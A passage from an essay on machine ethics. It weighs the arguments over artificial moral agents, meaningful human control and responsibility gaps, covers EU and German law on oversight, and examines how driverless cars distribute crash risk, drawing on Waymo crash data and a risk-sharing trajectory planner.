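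Formosa and Ryan's main objection is the burden on everyone outside the zones. They add that no zone is perfect, because a car can break down in front of another one and a person or an animal can get through the barrier. This second objection is fairly weak, since a few rare accidents on a closed road would hardly justify the effort of building moral judgement into every car. The first is more serious, and the burden has become easier to see now that robotaxis share ordinary streets with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. As Level 4 cars, robotaxis have a partial envelope, but limits on where they may go don't stop a boy from chasing his ball into the road. A partial envelope has been enough to run a taxi service, but most of the situations that people argue about can still arise within it.

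Envelopment may be more promising for care, where designers can divide the work into small jobs and limit each machine to one. A locked dispenser can release pills at set times, and a hoist can be designed to move only while a carer holds down a button. Neither machine needs moral judgement, but a human carer would still have to notice when a patient has left her pills untouched and seems confused.

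Simple, restricted machines save less labour than robots that can work alone. Adam Poulsen expects the worldwide shortage of caregivers to make artificial moral agents (AMAs) necessary in healthcare. Someone who gives that shortage a lot of weight will find simple machines less satisfactory, though a large number of them might help more than a few robots that work alone.

### The proposed moratorium

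Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by asking policymakers to "place a moratorium on the commercialization of robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". Academics could keep studying such robots while the ban protected users and the public. They are partly concerned about the word "moral", which they describe, in a borrowed phrase, as a "linguistic 'trojan horse'" because it brings in human ideas that don't apply to the computer. A buyer may come to believe that the robot cares about her, which helps sales but is bad for her. They would rather call the machines safe robots.

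Erica Neely replies that morality has less to do with feelings than this suggests. A utilitarian maximises welfare and a Kantian acts on principles that any rational being could adopt, and neither theory requires the agent to feel anything. This is a reasonable point about ethical theory, but the worry is about buyers, many of whom may assume that a moral machine also cares.

Alan Winfield builds experimental ethical robots and still agrees with much of the critique. He doesn't think explicit ethical agents are inevitable, and he doubts that using them in the real world would be wise. But he calls the moratorium "premature", because in 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes and nobody had started developing them commercially. If they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation, followed by stricter oversight than for other robots.

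Critics have also called the ban paternalistic, since it would stop people from buying such a robot even if they understood exactly what it could do. If the problem is that sellers mislead buyers, governments can address it in other ways, such as rules on advertising. The breathalyser story doesn't support a ban either. The lock has no moral reasoning and lets the woman down, but it is not obvious that anyone should ban such locks.

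Another difficulty is that the moratorium applies to robots that *claim* to reason ethically, so a manufacturer could drop the claim and sell the same machine. That might resolve a complaint about misleading language, but it would not address concerns about how the machine behaves.

### An Aristotelian objection

Sison and Redín (2021) also reject AMAs, but in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* they argue that van Wynsberghe and Robbins miss the deeper reasons to reject them. They start from Aristotle's theory that an action is voluntary, roughly, when it originates in the agent and the agent knows what they are doing. A machine can select the means to a goal, but people set the goal, and the machine can't depart from its algorithm.

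Sison and Redín also use Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, or making things, and *praxis*, or acting. The goal of making is separate from the maker, such as a finished table, while the goal of acting well is inseparable from the person who acts. They class what machines do as *poiesis*. They say that winning at chess is a goal outside the player, whereas the moral good concerns the agent as a whole, so skill in one domain can't amount to moral agency.

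On this view, people who describe machines as ethical are equivocating. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, but nobody would call it ethical. Even a machine with explicit ethical rules is only following an algorithm that happens to express ethical rules instead of mechanical ones.

This argument may be correct about moral agency in Aristotle's sense, but it doesn't settle much about design. Formosa and Ryan set aside consciousness and free will from the start, so they could accept most of the argument and use a different word for their machines. A company that builds a care robot would still have to decide whether the robot should weigh a patient's refusal of medicine against her health.

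Their replies to Formosa and Ryan's three kinds of case are more practical. If someone might fall into a river, designers can add safety rules and deploy a separate rescue robot. Machines will have to resolve conflicts between two people's safety, or between safety and another value, only if people let them, and the law could require a human in the loop. The rescue robot is a good answer, at least for emergencies that designers expect. The legal requirement is much more restrictive, because where no human could react in time, it would amount to a ban on driverless cars.

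That may have seemed a smaller sacrifice in 2021 than it does now. Sison and Redín noted that Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in self-driving cars and cited a projection that the change would take 30 years. But they also argue that machines, unlike people, can't take responsibility for their decisions, and that reason doesn't depend on the market.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Byford thinks the argument over safety and morality is partly semantic, because a machine may do the same thing whatever people call its software. Formosa and Ryan's head-counting car supports his view. They class it as a simple artificial moral agent, but a safety engineer could call the same code harm minimisation, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would then find it hard to object to it as a moral machine.

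Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that raises the same problem. Its sensors make it stop when something is close. If the user gets impatient, it lets her control the speed and direction, but it takes back control if she is about to hit something. Poulsen regards letting her take over as an ethical decision that favours her independence, though safety always comes first. An engineer could get much the same behaviour from a joystick and a proximity sensor without thinking about independence.

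For machines this simple, most of the disagreement disappears once both sides describe what the software does. The labels they use still have practical effects. Minimising harm requires someone to decide whether a cyclist's broken leg counts for as much as a passenger's, and how to compare a small risk to many people with a large risk to one. The term "harm minimisation" makes these decisions sound purely technical, and if a company treats them as safety settings, people outside the company may never get to argue about them. Calling the car "moral" is also misleading, because it suggests that the car has thought about the cyclist the way a person would.

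If everyone used "moral judgement" only in the strict sense of weighing moral considerations in the situation, both sides could agree that a driverless car makes morally significant choices and that its designers make value judgements when they write its rules. They would still disagree about whether a machine that weighed moral considerations for itself would fail less often than one that followed those rules, and neither van Wynsberghe and Robbins nor Formosa and Ryan offer measurements that would answer this. They would also disagree about how much usefulness to give up to keep machines in settings where fixed rules are good enough. Better data would help with that, but people who agreed on the data could still weigh mobility, independence and the risk to bystanders differently.

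Researchers also disagree about what the machine should respond to. Fossa imagines a patient whose illness has made her very weak but hasn't affected her judgement. A robot feeds her without hurting her. One day she decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her. A safety inspector who checked only for injuries would find nothing wrong. Calling the robot's behaviour a safety failure would mean broadening "safety" to include respect for her decision, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics covers more than safety. A designer could add a rule that the robot stops when the patient refuses food. The rule would work for this patient, but it might be disastrous for one who refused because she was delirious.

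## The argument that people should keep the moral decisions

Some philosophers think a person should make decisions such as what to do when a weak patient stops eating, even if a robot does the feeding. A nurse can talk to the patient, ask a doctor about delirium, call the family, and afterwards explain what she decided and why.

This view has a permissive and a strict version. On the permissive version, machines may act among people, sometimes with nobody watching, as long as people keep control of the moral choices. On the strict version, people should not give a machine any work that calls for moral judgement. On either version, people should not hand responsibility to artificial moral agents, but the permissive one could allow a well-designed robotaxi, while the strict one may require keeping it off the road.

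### Meaningful human control

The permissive version is usually called *meaningful human control*. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it meant that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars agreed with this principle, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required of engineers. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered an account of meaningful human control and suggested extending it to cars and healthcare.

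They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough to give anyone real control. The person may be able to influence only the least important parts of the process, may have so little information that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

Their own account adapts a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. This gives them two necessary conditions:

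- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would be different too.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for its effects.

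Tracking requires more than good results. The paper describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car could pass its tests by reacting to zebra crossings instead of the people on them, and then fail to react to a boy in the middle of the road.

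Scheutz's painkiller case suggests that obedience isn't enough to meet the tracking condition either. The robot follows its orders when it withholds the drug, but a sensible supervisor would want the patient to have it.

The idea behind tracing is familiar from drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people and a machine. The tracing condition fails when one person understands the machine and another is accountable for it. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in a care home if the manufacturer knew that its robot missed quiet signs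 of distress but the nurse in charge of the ward did not know.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the time. A driverless car could be under meaningful human control with no supervisor if it reliably followed traffic law and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, and if somebody at the company properly understood it. On this view, changing the surroundings can also help keep a car under control. If it can't deal safely with cyclists, for example, they can be given separate lanes, which is a form of envelopment.

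This means the account overlaps with the other positions more than it first appears to. In simple surroundings, fixed rules may track the relevant reasons well enough for safe design to be mostly sufficient. Where new situations keep arising, a system that adjusts to moral reasons begins to resemble a machine that makes moral judgements. Meaningful human control could therefore require an artificial moral agent in some settings, provided that it responds to human reasons.

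Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has the weapon under meaningful human control.

### Keeping machines out of moral work

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) defends a view much closer to the strict version. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. He asks us to imagine Adam, whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, then does what it suggests and sleeps well.

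Sparrow contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a reliable garage diagnose a noise in his car. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they made a reasonable choice. Adam seems shallow, and he can't excuse himself this way, because any remorse he feels later will be about his own decision, not the app's.

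Sparrow thinks moral advice gets its weight from the person giving it. We listen to some people about death or loyalty because their lives and the way they speak show that they understand what is at stake. A machine has no life of that kind. He also thinks it makes no sense to suppose that a machine could be tormented by guilt or changed by forgiveness, so no decision can be a moral decision *for* the machine. The designers or users do all the ethical thinking, and they become responsible even for situations they couldn't anticipate. He says this may be a strong reason not to use AI if the stakes are high enough.

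Sparrow mainly argues against building moral machines, but he notes that his argument also matters for machines that call a human when they face a dilemma. Such a machine has to recognise the dilemma first. A care robot that treats a refusal to eat as a delay in the meal schedule won't call anyone. This is a serious problem for the permissive version, at least when it relies on the machine to ask for help.

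Other writers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins report that the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey objects to calling machines "ethical" and wants safe machines instead. She thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that require moral competence. Johnson and Miller demand that responsibility stay with people, but this still allows a good deal of automation, because a company can remain responsible for a machine that nobody constantly supervises.

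Sparrow is probably right that Adam has behaved badly, but part of the problem is that Adam doesn't think about the app's answer at all. He might seem less shallow if he had used it to find considerations he had missed. It is also unclear how far the example applies to cars, since a boy who runs into the road needs the car to miss him, not advice from someone with moral authority. Sparrow accepts that people can design machines to be better or worse at reaching goals set in advance, and that these machines' choices can show more or less respect for people. So one could agree that no machine is ever moral in his sense and still want a car that weighs harms, if such a car protected people better.

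The strict version would also restrict some machines much more than others. Sparrow himself observes that crash decisions take a split second and that connections to human supervisors are unreliable, which suggests that onboard computers would have to make these decisions. The strict version would therefore amount to a ban on driverless cars, like the legal requirement that Sison and Redín suggested. In a care home, it might only mean that a robot carries the trays while a person sits with a patient who won't eat.

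### Who answers for the harm

If a nurse gives the wrong drug, the family can ask her to explain herself, and her employer can discipline her. Neither response makes much sense with a robot. If no human is to blame either, there seems to be a *responsibility gap*, which many people see as the main reason to keep humans in charge.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist because the idea is incoherent. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for something a machine did, but nobody can blame any human for it. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible.

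They also explain why people might believe in such gaps. Sometimes a harm is just an accident, as when a careful and sober driver hits someone because the sun was in her eyes. Sometimes the blame lies with designers, manufacturers or regulators, whom they call "enablers". Anyone who sets up a machine in order to escape blame is also to blame for setting it up. People may also be misled by comparing the car with a human driver, and assume that somebody must be to blame whenever a human driver would have been. If the car isn't a moral agent, a young child may be a better comparison, and nobody thinks that someone must be to blame for every mistake a child makes.

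The incoherence argument seems to succeed mostly by definition. A mother whose son is killed by a driverless car could accept that nobody is to blame and still think it was wrong to build a system in which nobody would be to blame. The argument doesn't address her complaint, which is about how people set up the system.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks put this complaint better. They say an agent has a *control gap* when its actual control over its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control here means the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In practice, an agent with a control gap exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A drunk driver has one as soon as he sets off, whether or not he hits anyone, and so does a car whose makers haven't prepared it for children. The concept has an advantage over talk of blame because people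 can look for a control gap and close it before anybody gets hurt.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that enablers have a duty to close control gaps, and list four ways to do so. The machine could become a moral agent, people could get meaningful human control over it, engineers could add safety barriers, or regulators and other institutions could restrict where and how it operates. These options cover all three positions in the dispute about cars and care robots, so the account gives no general reason to prefer human decisions. The best option depends on which one reduces the risk to an acceptable level. They say that this level may be stricter for machines than for people, but they don't say how strict.

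Compensation raises fewer difficulties than blame. Punishment requires fault, but a company can owe compensation simply because it caused the harm or profited from the machine. Users could also accept liability in advance. An injured cyclist could therefore get money for her treatment even if nobody was at fault.

Accountability may also conflict with safety. Suppose driverless cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, but nobody was to blame for some of the remaining deaths. Insisting on human drivers would give more victims' families somebody to blame, but far more people would die. It is hard to believe that accountability is worth those extra deaths. If driverless cars and human drivers were about equally safe, accountability could be a good reason to choose human drivers.

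The tracing condition may still be hard to meet in practice, because it requires a person who both understands the machine and knows that he or she will have to answer for it. If Allen and colleagues are right about how engineers build complex machines, there may be no such person. A company can help with this, for instance by giving a named engineer the authority to stop a release. It would have to address the problem whether its machines weighed moral considerations or followed fixed rules.

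### Machines that cannot want to do the right thing

Another objection is that people owe it to one another to leave decisions about harm to agents who can want to do the right thing. This objection would remain even if someone were responsible for every harm and machines made no more mistakes than people. A person who decides whom to harm can see that the choice is a moral one, think about it, and care about getting it right, while a machine might make the same choice without caring about anything. Similarly, few of us would accept a psychopath as a criminal judge, and a good sentencing record might not change our minds.

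The comparison with a judge is most convincing when a decision passes judgement on somebody or overrides their wishes. A patient who refuses food may reasonably want the person overriding that refusal to understand what doing so means. Nobody minds if a machine that sorts recycling has no moral insight. A crash is a less clear case. A human driver's main advantage is supposed to be caring about doing right, but in the half second before a collision drivers act on reflex, so that concern has little chance to affect what they do. Where moral concern does matter, the machine's lack of it is a reason not to delegate the decision, but a large enough reduction in deaths could outweigh that reason.

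Delegating a decision to a machine may also change which choices are acceptable. A driver usually has no duty to sacrifice her own life to save five strangers. But if a government sets the crash rules for every car, it has to treat all citizens' lives as equally valuable, so it may not be free to let each car favour its passenger.

It also doesn't follow that a robot may do something just because it lacks the intentions that help make the act wrong for a person. Many people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, and part of the explanation may be what the act shows about the pusher's intentions. A robot has no such intentions, but it would be strange to conclude that it may push him. One way to avoid this conclusion is to appeal to the man's right not to be pushed, which is the same whether a human or a robot does the pushing.

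### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has raised a concern she calls *moral deskilling*. Moral judgement is partly a skill, which people acquire through practice. If machines take over the decisions that give people this practice, people may get worse at moral judgement.

The worry that people would lose moral skill seems quite plausible for care work. A carer decides many times a day whether to insist that someone washes or to leave her alone, and whether to believe her when she says she is fine. Carers get better at these decisions by making them. If a robot handled most of them, new carers would get less practice, and if humans stepped in only for hard cases, they would no longer have the easy ones to learn from. The worry is less pressing for driving. Drivers do practise patience and consideration, but hardly anyone develops better moral judgment by making emergency swerves.

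Whether carers lose the skill will depend on how institutions use the time that machines save. A care home that buys a hoist could give its carers more time to talk to patients, or it could employ fewer carers. New carers might even learn something from a machine that explained its decisions. Deskilling is an objection to automating carers' decisions at all, not specifically to artificial moral agents, because a robot with fixed rules takes over those decisions just as thoroughly.

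### What the public wants

Most people seem to dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this aversion. The first six found it for morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, and a statistical analysis linked it to the perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel. The fifth and sixth studies found that it persisted when the decisions had good outcomes. The last three briefly tested ways to make machine decisions more acceptable by limiting the machine to an advisory role, making it seem more capable of experience, and making it seem more expert.

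The advisory role fits the permissive version well, but it may not be enough to win people's trust. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) report four pre-registered studies, with 2,604 participants in total, on AI systems that help people make ethical decisions. Participants expected these advisers to be utilitarian and distrusted those that were. According to the University of Kent's summary, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, trust depends not only on the AI's accuracy but also on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses.

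Other experiments ask related questions without repeating Bigman and Gray's design, so they are not replications, and their results are mixed:

- Researchers at the University of Helsinki had people read short stories in which a human or a robot made a decision in a trolley-like dilemma. As Neuroscience News reported in *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, participants judged the decision less ethically sound when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did. Some of the aversion may therefore be to machines that look like people.
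- *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* found that participants generally credited human drivers with more moral agency than AI. In one experiment the difference disappeared when both chose, on non-utilitarian grounds, to save the driver inside the car.
- Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, used a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting sacrifices one person to save them. Participants blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, and blamed a human more for acting.

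PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* likewise notes that people judge AI's moral choices more harshly than human ones in some studies and more leniently in others. Malle and Scheutz's result is especially awkward for anyone who cites public opinion in favour of the strict version, because people may not want robots to make moral decisions but also seem to blame a robot that does nothing.

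People's aversion to machines making moral decisions does justify some policies. A patient who wants a human to decide about her medicine has a claim to one, even if a robot would decide equally well, because it is her care. Governments have good reason to consult the public before companies let machines make moral decisions, and companies also have a commercial reason to listen.

But aversion isn't evidence that machines decide badly. The two studies with good outcomes suggest that people object to something besides the results. They may correctly perceive that moral decisions need a mind behind them, or they may be prejudiced, and we can't learn which from a survey. Sparrow, who opposes moral machines, warns against treating ethics as whatever most people currently believe, since majorities have been wrong, as they were about slavery. And if voters reject a safer car because they dislike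 the thought of software choosing whom to hit, some of the people who die as a result will be pedestrians who didn't share that dislike.

It is also hard to know how well people's answers about imagined dilemmas predict their behaviour. People now pay for robotaxi rides in several American cities, so they are willing to be passengers, but they may not have thought about the car's crash rules and might not approve of them.

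### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. A system could comply while making most decisions alone, as long as somebody could effectively intervene, because the article doesn't require a human to make each moral choice.

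These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

Even then, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars. The AI Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's rules on vehicle approval, though the European Commission must take requirements such as human oversight into account when it adds to those rules. Whether Article 14 covers a particular care robot depends on what the robot does and which product laws apply to it.

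Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is more specific. It allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, but each must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres for it. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to assess it. The supervisor must also contact the passengers after such a stop.

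The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. So under German law, if the car can wait for an answer, a person decides, and if it can't, the law relies on the car's programming, including rules on avoiding crashes. A supervisor couldn't have helped with the boy and his ball, because the car would have hit or missed him before the supervisor read the request.

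## What choices driving presents, and whether they can be settled in advance

German law relies on the car's programming when there is no time to ask a supervisor, so someone has to program a good answer beforehand. Whether anyone can do that depends on which choices come up in driving. Philosophers first concentrated on crashes that will injure someone whatever the car does. Later work is mostly about ordinary driving, where a car continually shifts small risks from one person to another.

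### Crashes that no car can avoid

In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), the transport researcher Noah Goodall gives an early account of why crashes might call for moral decisions. The paper starts from what roboticists call an *inevitable collision state*, in which a machine will hit something whatever it does next. A robot can check its planned path to avoid such states, but this can't always work on a public road, because nobody can fully predict what nearby people, animals and vehicles will do. Goodall imagines a driverless car waiting at a traffic light, boxed in by other cars, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and almost no reaction time, the car could not avoid a collision.

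Removing human drivers would reduce the problem but not end it. Goodall notes in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that a passenger car at 100 km/h takes three seconds to stop, and that there were 256,000 crashes with wildlife in the United States in 2000.

Goodall then argues that some of the choices before a crash are moral ones. In his example, a driverless car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash involving both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works if the bus swings back into its lane but will probably end in a severe crash. The software could score each path by adding up how bad its possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are:

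*f(X)* = Σ *s(x)* · *P(x | X)*

Here *X* stands for a path and its possible outcomes, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x | X)* is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that path. Goodall thinks the probabilities are part of the hard technical work and that the severity function is the hardest part morally. An engineer has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale, and decide whether a death in the car counts for as much as a death on the bus. Ignoring where people are sitting also settles the second question, because the function then counts them equally.

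The choice on the bridge is moral, but as Goodall himself points out, a programmer will have written the logic behind it months or years earlier.

### The Moral Machine and the move to ordinary driving

If designers have to choose the numbers, they could ask the public. The Moral Machine, an online survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues, did something similar. Visitors looked at pictures of a driverless car in an unavoidable crash and chose which of two groups should die. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and in whether they were crossing legally. The 2018 article in *Nature* reported about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences varied between regions, and the preference for the young was much weaker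 in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

The philosopher John Harris attacked the project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He reads it as an argument that starts with what the public would like to happen in a crash and ends with permission to program cars to kill accordingly. He rejects every step, arguing that a popular preference may be immoral or unlawful and that survey respondents can't consent on behalf of the person the car will hit. Harris also thinks the survey is based on abilities driverless cars don't have.

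Harris is right that a survey can't give this permission. Respondents also tended to favour people of higher social status, and it would be outrageous for a manufacturer to build that preference into a car. But the survey might still help a regulator who wants to know which rules people will find intolerable. A book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, gives the public a larger role than Harris would. It holds that, "like it or not", the people have to decide whom such cars save.

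Perhaps a bigger problem with the survey is that its respondents knew what would happen. Goodall calls the trolley problem "fairly straight-forward" because it contains one decision and the consequences of each option are certain. Real driving involves uncertainty about what other people will do and even about what is around the car.

Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) adds that crash dilemmas rest on assumptions that don't fit together well. The car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose its victim. He suggests studying mundane situations instead, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view, turning left across traffic or getting through a busy intersection. These come up constantly, and every car in a fleet handles them with the same software. How much a car slows at a half-hidden crosswalk hardly matters on one trip, but over millions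 of trips it affects how many pedestrians die and how long journeys take.

### What the crash records contain

Crash records now cover enough driving to be useful, although most come from one company. Waymo says its cars drove over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

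The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates of reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

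Both comparisons have limits. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. In the same article, the safety researcher Phil Koopman adds that a dashboard of totals can work as public relations because it plays down unusual cases. The IIHS's president says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

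None of these figures measure moral judgement. A car can crash less because it never gets tired, looks in every direction at once and brakes early, without taking anybody's interests into account. But the figures do help with one concern Goodall takes from the philosopher Patrick Lin, that a fall in total deaths could hide a rise among cyclists. Infobae reports Waymo's figures for separate groups: 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. If the company's numbers are right, the overall improvement does not hide a rise in injury crashes for any of these groups.

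### How often real dilemmas occur

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often driverless cars have had to choose between victims in a crash. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, said that the project's cars had never faced such a choice and that the answer would almost always be to brake. This is the company's own account, and its cars usually had a human behind the wheel at the time.

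Crash reports can't settle the question because they record only contact. Infobae explains that the federal reporting order defines a crash as any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. If a car swerved towards a cyclist to avoid a child and missed both, it would have made the kind of choice philosophers discuss, but there would be no crash to report.

The reports suggest that dilemmas are a small part of what goes wrong. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far this year. In 82 of them, the Waymo was standing still, and a stationary car can usually do little to protect anyone. More than 80% of the 186 caused no apparent injuries. The article also describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, none of which appeared to be Waymo's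 fault. Goodall would add that a car that isn't at fault can still face a choice, because it should try to protect people whose own mistakes have put them in danger.

Even if dilemmas are rare, a rough calculation suggests they could add up across a whole country. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one reportable crash in a thousand involved a real choice between victims. At the IIHS rate, 270 million miles would produce about 350 reportable crashes, so Waymo would probably not have faced a dilemma yet. But Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars did all of that driving at the same crash rate, they would have nearly four million reportable crashes and face almost 4,000 dilemmas a year. These totals are only illustrative, because highways and country roads differ from the streets where Waymo operates. Still, a national government would need to plan for cases that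 a manufacturer with a small fleet could reasonably ignore.

### How ordinary driving distributes risk

A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer and exposes oncoming traffic to slightly more danger. Goodall thinks any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, so drivers make ethical decisions all the time without noticing. In the later *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), he recommends that engineers borrow the methods of risk management and also consider how vulnerable a road user is and whether that person has consented to the risk or taken it voluntarily.

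The usual measure is *expected harm*, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity for the person concerned. On a severity scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible), a 10% chance of an injury rated 0.5 gives an expected harm of 0.05. Suppose that a car with one occupant can pass a cyclist in two ways. (The numbers are invented and far higher than in normal driving.)

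| | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Largest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Option B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Minimising total expected harm means choosing option A, which puts all of the risk on the cyclist. Minimising the largest risk to any one person means choosing option B, although B does more expected harm overall. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this, because the two rules give different answers even when every number is exactly right.

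An engineer could also combine the rules by giving each a weight. Let *t* be the weight on the total and *m* the weight on the largest individual risk. Option A then scores 0.05*t* + 0.05*m*, and option B scores 0.06*t* + 0.03*m*. If the car picks the lower score, it picks A only when *m* is less than half of *t*. Whoever sets the weights decides how much extra harm to accept for the sake of fairness.

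Minimising total harm can be unfair. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is less likely to be severely injured. If cars did this consistently, they would penalise people for protecting themselves.

### A planner that tries to share risk fairly

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich turned ideas like these into software. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that repeats four steps as the car drives:

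1. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four classes: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It gives a cost to each path in the best class available. For valid paths, the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If there are no valid paths, only risk counts.
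4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm from American crash records, using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. They left out age and sex. Mass matters a great deal. By their formula, if a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of the change in speed and the car about 6%. The cyclist therefore faces a much greater risk than the car's occupants, even though both are equally likely to be in the collision.

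The risk part of the cost has four terms. The first is the average risk to everyone in the scene, and the second is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. In the cyclist example, option A has the lower average risk (0.025 against 0.03), but option B has the smaller average difference (0 against 0.05). With equal weights on these two terms, the planner would choose B.

Like the rule in the table, the third term is about the worst-off person, but it measures the greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever the probability. Suppose the cyclist's 0.05 under option A is a 10% chance of an injury rated 0.5, while the 0.03 under option B is a 3% chance of the worst possible injury. Minimising the largest individual risk still leads to B, but the planner's third term favours A. Both rules could be described as "protect the worst-off", so that instruction would not tell an engineer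 which one to program.

The fourth term gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they have broken a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of a car because they know it will stop. The boy who chases his ball into the road has broken a rule too, and few people would want his safety to count for less. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the reduction to future research. They concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, but a car would often be unable to tell the two apart.

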